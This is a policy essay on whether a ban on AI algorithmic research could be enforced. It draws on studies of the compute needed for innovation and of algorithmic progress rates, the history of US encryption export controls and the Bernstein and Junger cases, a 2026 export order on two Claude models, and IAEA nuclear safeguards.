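If the panels mostly chose the same papers, and these included most of the methods that later made training cheaper, a fairly small office could enforce a ban with written categories. If the panels could catch those methods only by prohibiting a third of the field, governments would do better to limit large clusters to a list of approved methods and leave small experiments alone.

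## How much computing power research on methods needs, and how better methods weaken limits on chips

A ban can safely leave small experiments alone only if researchers cannot discover much with them. Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced the methods used in two large models and found that a limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of those methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, concluded that the most valuable methods help mainly in large training runs, which are harder to hide. A limit on chips would stay effective much longer if researchers working in secret needed large runs to make progress.

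### The methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

Barnett chose Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3 because they were among the most capable open models at release and their developers had described the training in detail. He also looked at three earlier models that these two were based on. He listed the methods the developers had used for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. This gave him 36 innovations, including the transformer, the optimiser AdamW and several ways of doing the same arithmetic faster.

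For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate the total number of operations and how many operations per second the researchers' chips could perform. The total included the FLOP of every model the researchers trained, even those trained only for comparison. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they carry out a mathematically identical calculation more efficiently and a few training steps are enough to test them. But some of these nine needed hundreds of chips at once.

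The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips of a 2016 design. Together those chips had less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100. A single H100 running at 40% of its top speed could repeat all the experiments in

4 × 10¹⁹ / (0.4 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 10⁵ seconds

or a little over a day.

A cap on total operations at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would also have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He thinks the same is true of American export controls, because rival countries probably already have enough hardware for this research.

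By his figures, in 24 of the 36 cases the experiments for each case took less than 10²² FLOP in total, so no single training run would have needed permission under the MIRI draft agreement. But five of those 24 used the equivalent of 50 or more H100s, and the draft would place that much hardware in monitored facilities.

### Is half the right figure?

Barnett could determine the hardware used for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Ten of the other 13 took more than 10²² FLOP, which eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need over a month to perform. The developers of those ten probably used bigger clusters, so the true share of innovations developed with less computing power than eight H100s may be less than half.

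The requirements have also risen quickly. Excluding negligible cases, the number of operations used to develop an innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the amount of hardware by about 2.1. Computing power per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more. Only five of the 28 innovations from before 2024 took more than 10²² FLOP, compared with seven of the eight from 2024. If the trend continues, Barnett expects the median innovation in 2028 to use about 1,000 H100s and the median total, again excluding negligible cases, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would be much more likely to notice a project of that size.

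But these are the amounts researchers used, which may be more than they needed. A company with thousands of spare chips has little reason to economise. Barnett expects that under a strict limit, people would run smaller experiments, give up on unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that suit small computers.

Other gaps in the data make research seem to need less computing power than it does. Published papers rarely include failed experiments, and a later team often tests a method at a larger scale than its inventors did. Barnett also had no access to the methods that companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep secret. He suggests interviewing researchers about how much of their computing goes into work they never publish.

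### Methods that improve with scale

In 2024, Anson Ho and others estimated that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tried to find out which methods were responsible.

They began by changing one component of a small transformer at a time and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold improvement over an LSTM, the older type of network that the transformer largely replaced, rather than the 21.7-fold improvement predicted by multiplying the individual results. Ten papers that each save 10% could therefore save less together than multiplication suggests.

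The team then trained LSTMs, early-style transformers and modern transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. For each type they fitted the formula

loss = 1.9 + A × C⁻ᵅ

where C is the training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that even a perfect model would have on this text. A larger exponent α means that extra compute helps more. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the early one and 0.067 for the LSTM.

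To match an LSTM trained with C FLOP, a modern transformer therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or about C^0.72. The saving grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C. The team extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and estimated that switching to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Dividing compute better between larger models and more text reduced it by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold improvement the team could explain.

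The extrapolation is very long. The final experiments took three days on eight older chips, and the largest were tens of thousands of times smaller than the training runs of 2023. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to about 36,000 times, even with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed. Researchers have also spent far more time tuning transformers than LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better at large scale.

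Sanderson, Foley and colleagues found a similar pattern in another set of small experiments, reported in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Combining methods they expected to help at every scale reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. Methods they expected to help mainly at large scale made the smaller models worse and made little difference to the larger ones. They conclude that hardware controls may slow progress but cannot stop all of it.

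### Inventing a method and using it

The transformer fits both sets of results. Its inventors needed less computing power than one H100 provides, but most of its value appears in training runs far larger than theirs. Inspectors who watched only large clusters would not have seen the transformer until it was used in those larger runs.

Some research is easier to detect because it requires testing methods on larger clusters. A method can look mediocre in a small model but be excellent in a large one, or the reverse. Scher notes that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that do well in small tests scale poorly. But he also writes that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of compute holds back frontier research.

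A secret project could skip the check and gamble on the ideas that look best, though it might not even need to gamble. Gundlach and colleagues compared two standard optimisers and found that the advantage of one over the other stayed about the same as the models grew. If the graduate student's optimiser behaves the same way, her experiments at home are a good guide to its value on a frontier system.

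### How quickly the need for compute falls

As methods improve, inspectors have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Peter Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* that the legal limit on training runs would also have to fall, and that algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse.

The usual figure for the yearly improvement is threefold, which Ho and his colleagues estimated in 2024. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is one of many works that rely on it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar figures: a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about threefold based on the falling prices of open models.

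Newer estimates of the yearly improvement differ widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale of capability, gives a main estimate of sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with the least compute, and gets a factor of 16 to 60. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho reviews this evidence and gives a personal best guess of tenfold. The newest experimental figure, from Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), is much lower, at 1.57 times a year in small models.

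| Estimate | Yearly factor | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3 (range 1.5 to 64) | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 (range 2 to 50) | Scores on many tests, mostly reflecting pre-training |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | Catching up with earlier models, including later stages of training, 2023–2025 |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 10 (range 2 to 50) | All stages of training |
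| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Small experiments extrapolated to large runs, 2012–2023 |
| Patel and Han | 1.57 (range 1.49 to 1.65) | Small experiments with the models and data of 2019–2025 |

### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from having too few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, did about as well on tests and used around a fifth of the compute. Treating that as a month of progress in methods would imply that methods improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, each year. More careful estimates use more models, but often only a handful for each level of capability.

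Statistical models need less data of this kind, but their results depend on their assumptions. The 2024 estimate assumes that every company has equally good methods at any time, which Ho now calls clearly false. He cites Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting this might cut the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth.

The estimates also count different things. MIRI includes post-training, in which developers teach a pre-trained model to follow instructions or reason at length. Gundlach and colleagues leave it out, although by one estimate they cite, the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have.

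Catching up is also easier than being first. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. In an early example from Ho, the small model kept 97% of the larger one's capabilities using 3% of the original training compute. Most estimates count only the small model's compute, so distillation makes methods appear to improve very quickly. Someone building the first superintelligence would have no superintelligence to copy. MIRI's figure of 60 therefore better indicates how soon a violator could reproduce an existing model than how soon anyone could go beyond it.

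Data has improved along with methods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so tenfold progress each year would mean roughly a millionfold improvement. Ho finds that hard to believe because the two models' designs do not differ that much. He thinks much of the gain came from better data, and much of the rest from using a few scale-dependent methods in ever larger runs.

To test the role of data, Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of model recipes and text collections, using one published recipe and one public collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. On ten fairly easy sets of questions, better data reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12 over the whole period, while better recipes reduced it by a factor of only 3.7. A ban that covered new architectures and optimisers but allowed better ways of filtering text would have missed the larger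 source of progress at this scale. Patel and Han warn that data may matter less in big models. They also think the main value of the better recipes was to make very large training runs possible, which their experiments could not measure.

### How long a limit on chips would last

The time for which a limit on chips works depends on the distance between the compute that a dangerous system needs and the compute that someone can hide. Call these C and U. If better methods divide the requirement by a factor g each year, it falls from C to U after

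t = ln(C/U) / ln(g) years.

Suppose that a dangerous system takes as much compute as a frontier training run when the ban begins, and that this is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose also that a violator has 16 H100s, the most that the MIRI draft lets anyone keep outside a monitored facility. In a year at 40% of their top speed, these chips perform

16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

That run would break the draft's rule requiring permission for training, but inspectors might not find it. The violator is short by a factor of 2,500, and ln 2,500 is about 7.8.

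| Yearly factor g | Years until 16 H100s are enough | Years if a ban cuts progress to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 17 | 173 |
| 2.1 | 10.5 | 105 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 71 |
| 6 | 4.4 | 44 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 34 |
| 60 | 1.9 | 19 |

Cutting progress to a tenth means cutting its logarithmic rate to a tenth, so that a threefold improvement takes ten years instead of one. If progress is proportional to research effort, this matches the upper end of Scher's informal guess that 1–10% of effort would survive criminalisation. Progress could slow by less than this if AI systems take over the research.

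The long times in the last column are the best argument for restricting research as well as chips. Chip limits alone would hold for about seven years at a factor of three, which might be enough for a temporary pause, but for less than two years at a factor of 60.

All these figures depend on assumptions that could easily be wrong:

- The target. If a dangerous system takes only 10²⁴ FLOP, the violator is short by a factor of five and needs just a year and a half at threefold progress. If it takes a hundred times as much as a frontier run, the wait rises from 7.1 to 11.3 years.
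- The hidden chips. With 10,000 H100s, the lower end of Scher's guess for the whole world, a violator would be short by a factor of only four. At threefold progress that takes 1.3 years, or about 13 years under the ban instead of 71.
- A single site. Better ways of spreading one training run over many sites would weaken the limit too, because violators could combine clusters that are each small enough to escape monitoring.
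- Access to methods. The violator has to know every improvement. If hidden groups keep their discoveries from one another, each of them will progress more slowly.

### What scale-dependence changes

The formula also assumes that past rates of progress apply to a fixed target, but training runs grew while methods improved. If the transformer's advantage rises with compute, some of the apparent progress came from building bigger clusters, and that part would stop when the clusters stopped growing.

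In August 2026, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* worked this out from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. From 2017 to 2025, methods improved by a factor of about 21,400 if the compute of each year's models could grow, but only 155 at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. The second figure is a factor of about 1.9 a year, and with that value of g, 16 H100s would be enough after about 12 years instead of seven. Almost all of the 155-fold improvement came from the switch to transformers, so without another such change the wait would be much longer. Forethought infers that a strict cap on training runs would work better than people had thought, and that a ban on research is therefore less necessary.

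This is a good reason to doubt the threefold figure, but it doesn't make small clusters harmless. In a year, 16 H100s can perform about 200,000 times as many operations as the 10¹⁸ FLOP in Forethought's comparison. That is also more than the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP at which Gundlach's team estimates that the transformer's advantage is several hundredfold. A violator with 16 H100s could therefore benefit from methods that look unimpressive in a laboratory test.

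A single breakthrough could also shorten the wait. If someone found a replacement that beat the transformer by as much as the transformer beats the LSTM at 2023 levels, a factor of 352, the violator's shortfall would drop from a factor of 2,500 to about seven. At threefold progress a year, closing the remaining gap would take less than two years. Nobody knows whether such a replacement exists, but the transformer's history shows that inventing one might not take many chips.

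Scale-dependence is a problem for plans that restrict methods but let clusters grow. In the *AI 2040* scenario, training runs grow from about 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² in 2035. Forethought thinks this growth would make new methods harder to miss. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so researchers could hardly have overlooked it. By this reasoning, restrictions on methods work best when governments also cap the size of training runs.

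### What to measure

Ho would like to see experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues at larger scales. Researchers could train models with and without each of 20 published methods, in steps from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI estimates that one run at 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, so testing 20 methods and one baseline at that scale would cost roughly $21 million. The smaller runs would add little to the total. If the same methods proved best in small runs and large ones, a hidden team could choose its methods without a big cluster. If small runs were often misleading, inspectors could expect serious projects to seek more chips.

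Nobody can learn how quickly people with few chips would find new methods by studying companies that had plenty. To find out, a government could give some research teams 16 H100s each and others 1,000, let them all work for a year, and then test every team's best methods in the same large training run. Suppose the well-equipped teams cut the compute requirement by a factor of 3 and the others by a factor of 1.7. On a logarithmic scale, the teams with fewer chips would have progressed about half as fast, since ln 1.7 / ln 3 ≈ 0.48, and the wait of 7.1 years would become about 15. The organisers would have to keep the results secret, because a successful experiment would produce the kind of methods that a ban is meant to prevent.

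## What happened when governments tried to control encryption

A ban on general machine-learning methods would leave governments with many methods to keep secret. The United States spent decades trying to stop the spread of encryption methods, which scramble a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Critics of AI restrictions often cite this history because the government gave up most of its controls in 2000.

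### From munition to ordinary software

During the Cold War, the United States put encryption on its Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles. Exporting it without a State Department licence was a crime, although Americans could use any encryption at home. The rules protected the work of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and deciphers foreign communications.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to write in code had to agree on a secret key beforehand. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University proposed avoiding this by giving each person a public key for locking messages and a private key for unlocking them. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a practical version in 1977 and published it in a journal in 1978.

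Suppose the public key consists of the numbers 3 and 33, and the message is the number 4. The sender raises 4 to the power of 3, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient, whose private key is 7, raises 31 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message. Anyone who notices that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out the private key. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time. The method is so short that activists later printed it on T-shirts.

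Secrecy had already failed once by then. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found essentially the same method in 1973. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but the MIT team discovered it independently just four years after Cocks did. Far more people work on machine learning today than worked on codes in the 1970s, so an AI method might not stay secret even that long, unless a ban drove most of them out of the field.

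In 1977, an NSA employee wrote to a professional society of engineers, warning that its conferences might break the arms export rules. The next year, the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and withdrew it after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then asked researchers to cooperate. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers send their papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication. The agency could suggest changes, which the researchers could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

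Some authors took part in the voluntary review scheme, but it could not stop anyone determined to publish. In 1989, the NSA asked Xerox to hold back a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. A copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy activist, who posted it online. Voluntary review of AI papers would have the same weakness, though it would show officials what cooperative researchers were doing.

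Personal computers then made strong encryption available to anyone. In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away a program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's code as a book. Volunteers in Europe rebuilt a later version of the software by scanning thousands of printed pages.

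In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let the police decode them with legal authorisation. Two government agencies would each hold half of a spare key for every chip. A year later, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a way to keep the encryption but block police access. Each call carried a block of data that let the police identify the chip's key, and the receiving chip checked this block with a 16-bit checksum. Someone who tried random blocks could expect a false one to pass after about 65,536 (2¹⁶) attempts. Few people bought the chip, and the plan had failed by 1996. On-chip controls for AI could have similar flaws, but buyers of advanced AI chips have very few suppliers, whereas phone buyers could choose a product without Clipper.

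In December 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the arms export rules to the Commerce Department's export rules. Exporters still needed licences, and the rules treated posting code on the internet as an export if foreigners could read it. The Ninth Circuit noted in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) that the rules exempted printed code but not the same code on a floppy disk. In January 2000, the department let companies export most retail encryption products after one technical review and let people post open-source code if they notified the government.

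Encryption products are still on the Commerce Department's control list. Some require a review or regular reports, and exports to embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea generally still need a licence. But since 2021, people who publish source code for standard encryption methods have not had to notify anyone.

### Weaker products and lost time

The controls held back products much more than ideas. Cryptographers kept publishing, but for much of the 1990s American companies could easily export software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. In 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break one message from the export edition of Netscape's web browser in eight days. The American edition used 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values.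 At the same speed, trying them would have taken nearly 7 × 10²⁴ years.

The NSA presumably read a good deal of foreign traffic that stronger products would have hidden, but outsiders can't measure how much. Nobody can say how much the controls delayed the adoption of strong encryption, since patents and slow computers also held it back. Weak encryption from that era was still causing trouble in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using export-grade keys.

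The Ninth Circuit found ample evidence that the controls also led some cryptographers to censor themselves for fear of harming future licence applications. Such caution would be a partial success for a ban on AI methods, whose purpose is to slow research, but it would also discourage researchers from criticising the officials who review their work.

### What the courts decided

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein invented an encryption method he called Snuffle. He wrote a paper about it, two programs in C and later a set of instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of them. According to *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, a case page by the EFF, the digital-rights group that supported him, he also had to register as an arms dealer.

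Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. He also worried that he might have to turn away foreign students, according to *Junger v. Daley*, a case summary by the ACLU of Ohio, whose lawyers represented him. In 1997, the Commerce Department decided that export rules covered four of his five programs. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but he would need one for an electronic copy containing the controlled software.

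Both men argued that the rules were a prior restraint because they required government permission before speaking or publishing. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, makes prior restraints very hard to justify.

| Court | What it held | What became of the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| District court in California, 1996 and 1997 | Source code is speech, and the licensing rules are an unlawful prior restraint | The judge suspended her order against the rules while the government appealed |
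| Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, May 1999 | By two votes to one, the licensing rules for encryption source code are an unlawful prior restraint | The court withdrew the opinion in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but never reheard it |
| District court in Ohio, 1998 | Encryption source code is not expressive enough for First Amendment protection | The Sixth Circuit reversed this |
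| Sixth Circuit, April 2000 | The First Amendment protects source code | The ruling stands, but the court did not decide whether the licensing rules were lawful |

The Ninth Circuit's majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. It objected that officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy, with no more specific criteria. It also objected that the 90-day limit on decisions did not apply once officials referred an application to the President, and that applicants could not appeal to a court. The judges emphasised that their holding was narrow and did not treat all software as expressive. A scheme with clear criteria, firm deadlines and access to the courts might therefore have survived.

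In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that code is protected speech even though a computer can run it. Courts consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. Under this test, known as intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that the harm is real and that the rule will directly reduce it. The judges added that national security can outweigh free speech, but they found too little evidence in the record to decide whether it did here. They sent the case back so that the district court could consider the new rules of January 2000.

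Bernstein eventually lost his case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit sent it back to the district court in April 2000 after the rules changed. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but in 2003 the judge who had twice ruled in his favour held that he lacked standing because he did not have a sufficient personal stake to sue over them.

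The government itself relaxed the encryption export controls, and no final judgment struck them down. The risk of losing in court may have encouraged the change, as may pressure from software companies. Other courts have since treated code as at least partly expressive, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether code is free speech. Popular accounts nevertheless often credit these cases with establishing that it is and with ending the export controls.

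### Papers, code and experiments

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers how American courts might treat restrictions on AI. MIRI, which lists the paper as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), calls it a starting point because constitutional law is outside MIRI's expertise. The paper contains mistakes. For example, Mark and Scher describe Snuffle, an encryption program, as a tool for finding security flaws, and write that the government withdrew the Bernstein case, when the court withdrew its own opinion. But their main distinction, between publishing research and building systems, is useful.

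A rule that let officials classify the graduate student's paper and stop her from publishing it would be a classic prior restraint. Mark and Scher think the government would have to prove that publication threatened "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, a phrase from a concurring opinion in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government would struggle to prove this about an optimiser, because it could do no harm until someone else combined it with many chips and perhaps other discoveries. A district judge did block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but in that case the government could cite the cities that nuclear weapons had already destroyed.

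Congress could instead punish her after she published. That would not be a prior restraint, but the law would still single out speech for its content, so it would probably face strict scrutiny. The government would have to show that the law served a compelling interest and restricted little more speech than necessary.

The most helpful precedent for the government may be *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban training for designated terrorist groups, even training in peaceful ways of resolving conflicts. Mark and Scher, who use the case to defend limits on releasing models, point out that the government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. The case is less helpful against the student because the ban covered work done for or with particular foreign groups, not independent publication.

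Her code would probably have some protection too, but less. Mark and Scher find that courts have often upheld rules aimed at what software does, citing cases about software that breaks copy protection, simulates nuclear reactors or gives automated trading advice. A court might therefore accept a limit on distributing a working optimiser. That limit alone would achieve little, because a competent programmer or an AI system could write the program from the equations in her paper. Bernstein's English instructions were similarly close to code, being almost a word-for-word translation of his program.

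Mark and Scher think a model's parameters probably aren't protected as speech, because nobody discusses individual parameters and they instruct a machine rather than inform a person. If they are right, it would be easier for a government to restrict finished models, but not the methods used to train them.

Running an experiment is mainly conduct rather than speech, and Mark and Scher place hardware outside the First Amendment. The Ninth Circuit compared the encryption rules with building permits, which affect a newspaper that wants a new printing plant but give officials little chance to censor it. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on training runs would resemble a building permit, since it would apply to everyone whatever they planned to write. A ban on a tiny experiment because of what someone might learn from it would be easier to challenge. The Ninth Circuit's majority suggested, though not as part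 of its holding, that blocking the flow of scientific ideas, as opposed to products, would strike at the heart of the First Amendment.

American law thus gives the government the most freedom over large clusters, which are also the easiest to inspect. A review office for smaller projects would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it had published criteria, short deadlines and a duty to justify refusals in court. Clear criteria are harder to write into a law than deadlines and appeals, as Article VIII of the MIRI draft illustrates.

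A treaty would not remove these limits. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), four of the Supreme Court's justices wrote that no agreement with another country can free the government from the Constitution, and lawyers generally accept this. Article VIII's requirement to prevent publication could therefore be easier to carry out in China than in the United States, which might make each government doubt whether the other was complying. Mark and Scher also expect federal agencies to need a new law from Congress before they could license AI or classify research.

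### Would controls on AI methods fail for the same reasons?

The encryption controls only partly tested whether a government can ban a method. Americans could always use strong encryption at home and publish papers about it, while the government tried to keep encryption products from foreigners. A law against AI research would restrict people's work much more, but governments would not have to keep a program inside one country while letting millions of people there use it.

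Anyone with a copy of PGP could encrypt messages on an ordinary computer, but a frontier training method is of little use without thousands of chips. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in Persuasion that a ban on superintelligence is enforceable because building it requires a large industrial process, as building nuclear weapons does. He expects enforcers to lose this advantage within years as chips and algorithms improve. The need for chips also limits using a method more than inventing one, since the inventors of the transformer needed less computing power than one H100 chip provides.

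The United States could not control the foreign supply of encryption alone. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, so strict American rules often sent customers elsewhere. Foreign supply would weaken an American ban on AI methods in the same way, because Chinese companies develop and publish their own. A treaty that China joined and enforced would remove much of the problem. No comparable treaty against civilian encryption existed, so the history of encryption controls provides little evidence of how well one would work.

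Commercial demand helped defeat the encryption controls, because banks and online shops needed strong encryption and software companies were losing sales abroad. AI companies also have a lot to lose and would lobby against a ban. But customers use an encryption method directly, while chatbot users rarely care which optimiser trained the model. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models, so the strongest demand for new methods would come from the companies that train models, and there are far fewer of them than there were users of encryption.

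AI methods are as easy to copy as encryption was. The main difference is that AI companies often profit from keeping a good method secret, whereas cryptographers distrust secret ciphers because they gain confidence in a cipher only after many experts have tried and failed to break it. AI companies' interests therefore partly match those of a government that wants to restrict the method. But employees can still take it to a rival, and export rules cannot recall a paper that is already public.

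The NSA also benefited from every foreign message that remained easy to read, even if a few people used PGP. Partial success would help much less if one violator could defeat the ban, so the comparison is more encouraging for a ban meant to delay the technology for a few years.

### The June 2026 order on two Claude models

On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls to two Anthropic AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was a version of the more powerful Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer.

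The order did not give a specific reason. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that other public models could find the same minor software flaws, and it wanted a process with clear rules based on technical facts. The Ninth Circuit had made a similar complaint in 1999, that export officials had almost unlimited discretion.

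The government began to relax the order within two weeks. It first let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to a letter by the Commerce Secretary cited in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The newspaper calls the controls the first major use of export law against AI models rather than chips. The Biden administration had issued a rule in January 2025 that required licences to export the parameters of some advanced models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

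The shutdown was expensive for Anthropic, and critics said it gave Chinese developers time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). The same commercial and foreign pressures had weakened the encryption controls over many years, but this time the government reversed course in 18 days.

The order showed that a government can stop public access to a model almost at once, as long as the company keeps the model on servers it controls. Nobody could withdraw a published optimiser that way. If the government applied the same rule to an unpublished method, a company would have to keep the method from its own foreign employees, who do much of the research at many AI laboratories. That could slow the work considerably without anyone reading private messages. But the rule would not affect a method already in a public paper,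 because export law generally exempts published research.

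## What controls on plutonium and on biological research achieved

Governments have controlled plutonium far more successfully than encryption. Supporters of a ban on AI methods often compare it to nuclear arms control, which combines two systems. International inspectors track the material needed for a bomb, while national secrecy laws protect the knowledge of how to build one. A ban on methods resembles the secrecy laws, which have a weaker record than the inspections. Biology offers a closer comparison, because scientists and governments have several times paused or banned experiments for fear of what they might produce.

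### How inspectors keep track of nuclear material

Nuclear weapons are made from plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises this share, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Fissile Materials Basics*, calls it the main barrier to producing uranium for weapons. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20% uranium-235, although weapons typically use 90% or more. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a chemical plant then has to separate it from intensely radioactive waste.

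The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna check their nuclear material. These checks, known as safeguards, work in four steps:

1. Declaration. The government tells the agency what nuclear material it has and where, and submits the design of each facility.
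2. Accounting. The operator records everything that enters or leaves, and regularly measures what is there.
3. Seals and cameras. Inspectors seal containers and install cameras, so that they can tell whether anyone moved material while they were away.
4. Inspection. Inspectors compare the operator's books with the government's reports, weigh and measure material, and take samples for laboratories to analyse.

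The accounting rests on a simple sum:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg, ships 40 kg and ends with 108 kg, 2 kg is missing. Someone may have stolen it, it may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly wrong. In a plant that separates 8 tonnes a year and measures it to within 1%, the error could be up to 80 kg. Inspectors relying on accounting alone could miss the loss of enough plutonium for several bombs, so they also need the seals and cameras.

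The agency judges missing material against a "significant quantity", which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that this is the approximate amount for which the agency cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. It allows for losses during manufacturing, and a bomb could contain less. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. A study published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center repeats an earlier argument that the agency's figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large.

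These numbers determine how often inspectors must visit. Moore writes that if the agency halved the figure for plutonium, it would need to inspect about twice as often, which it could hardly afford. The agency's budget therefore partly determines its figures. Regulators enforcing a legal limit on training compute would face the same budget pressure more often, because better methods keep making a given amount of compute more useful, while plutonium does not become more explosive.

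The system is small for its task. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) puts spending on nuclear verification in 2026 at €171.4 million, 39% of the operational budget. By the IAEA's count, its safeguards department had about 870 staff around 2022, of whom about 275 regularly inspected sites. The department is responsible for more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, so the verification budget comes to roughly €130,000 for each. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals. The EU complained that €124.2 million of governments' contributions for 2025, nearly a third, was still unpaid.

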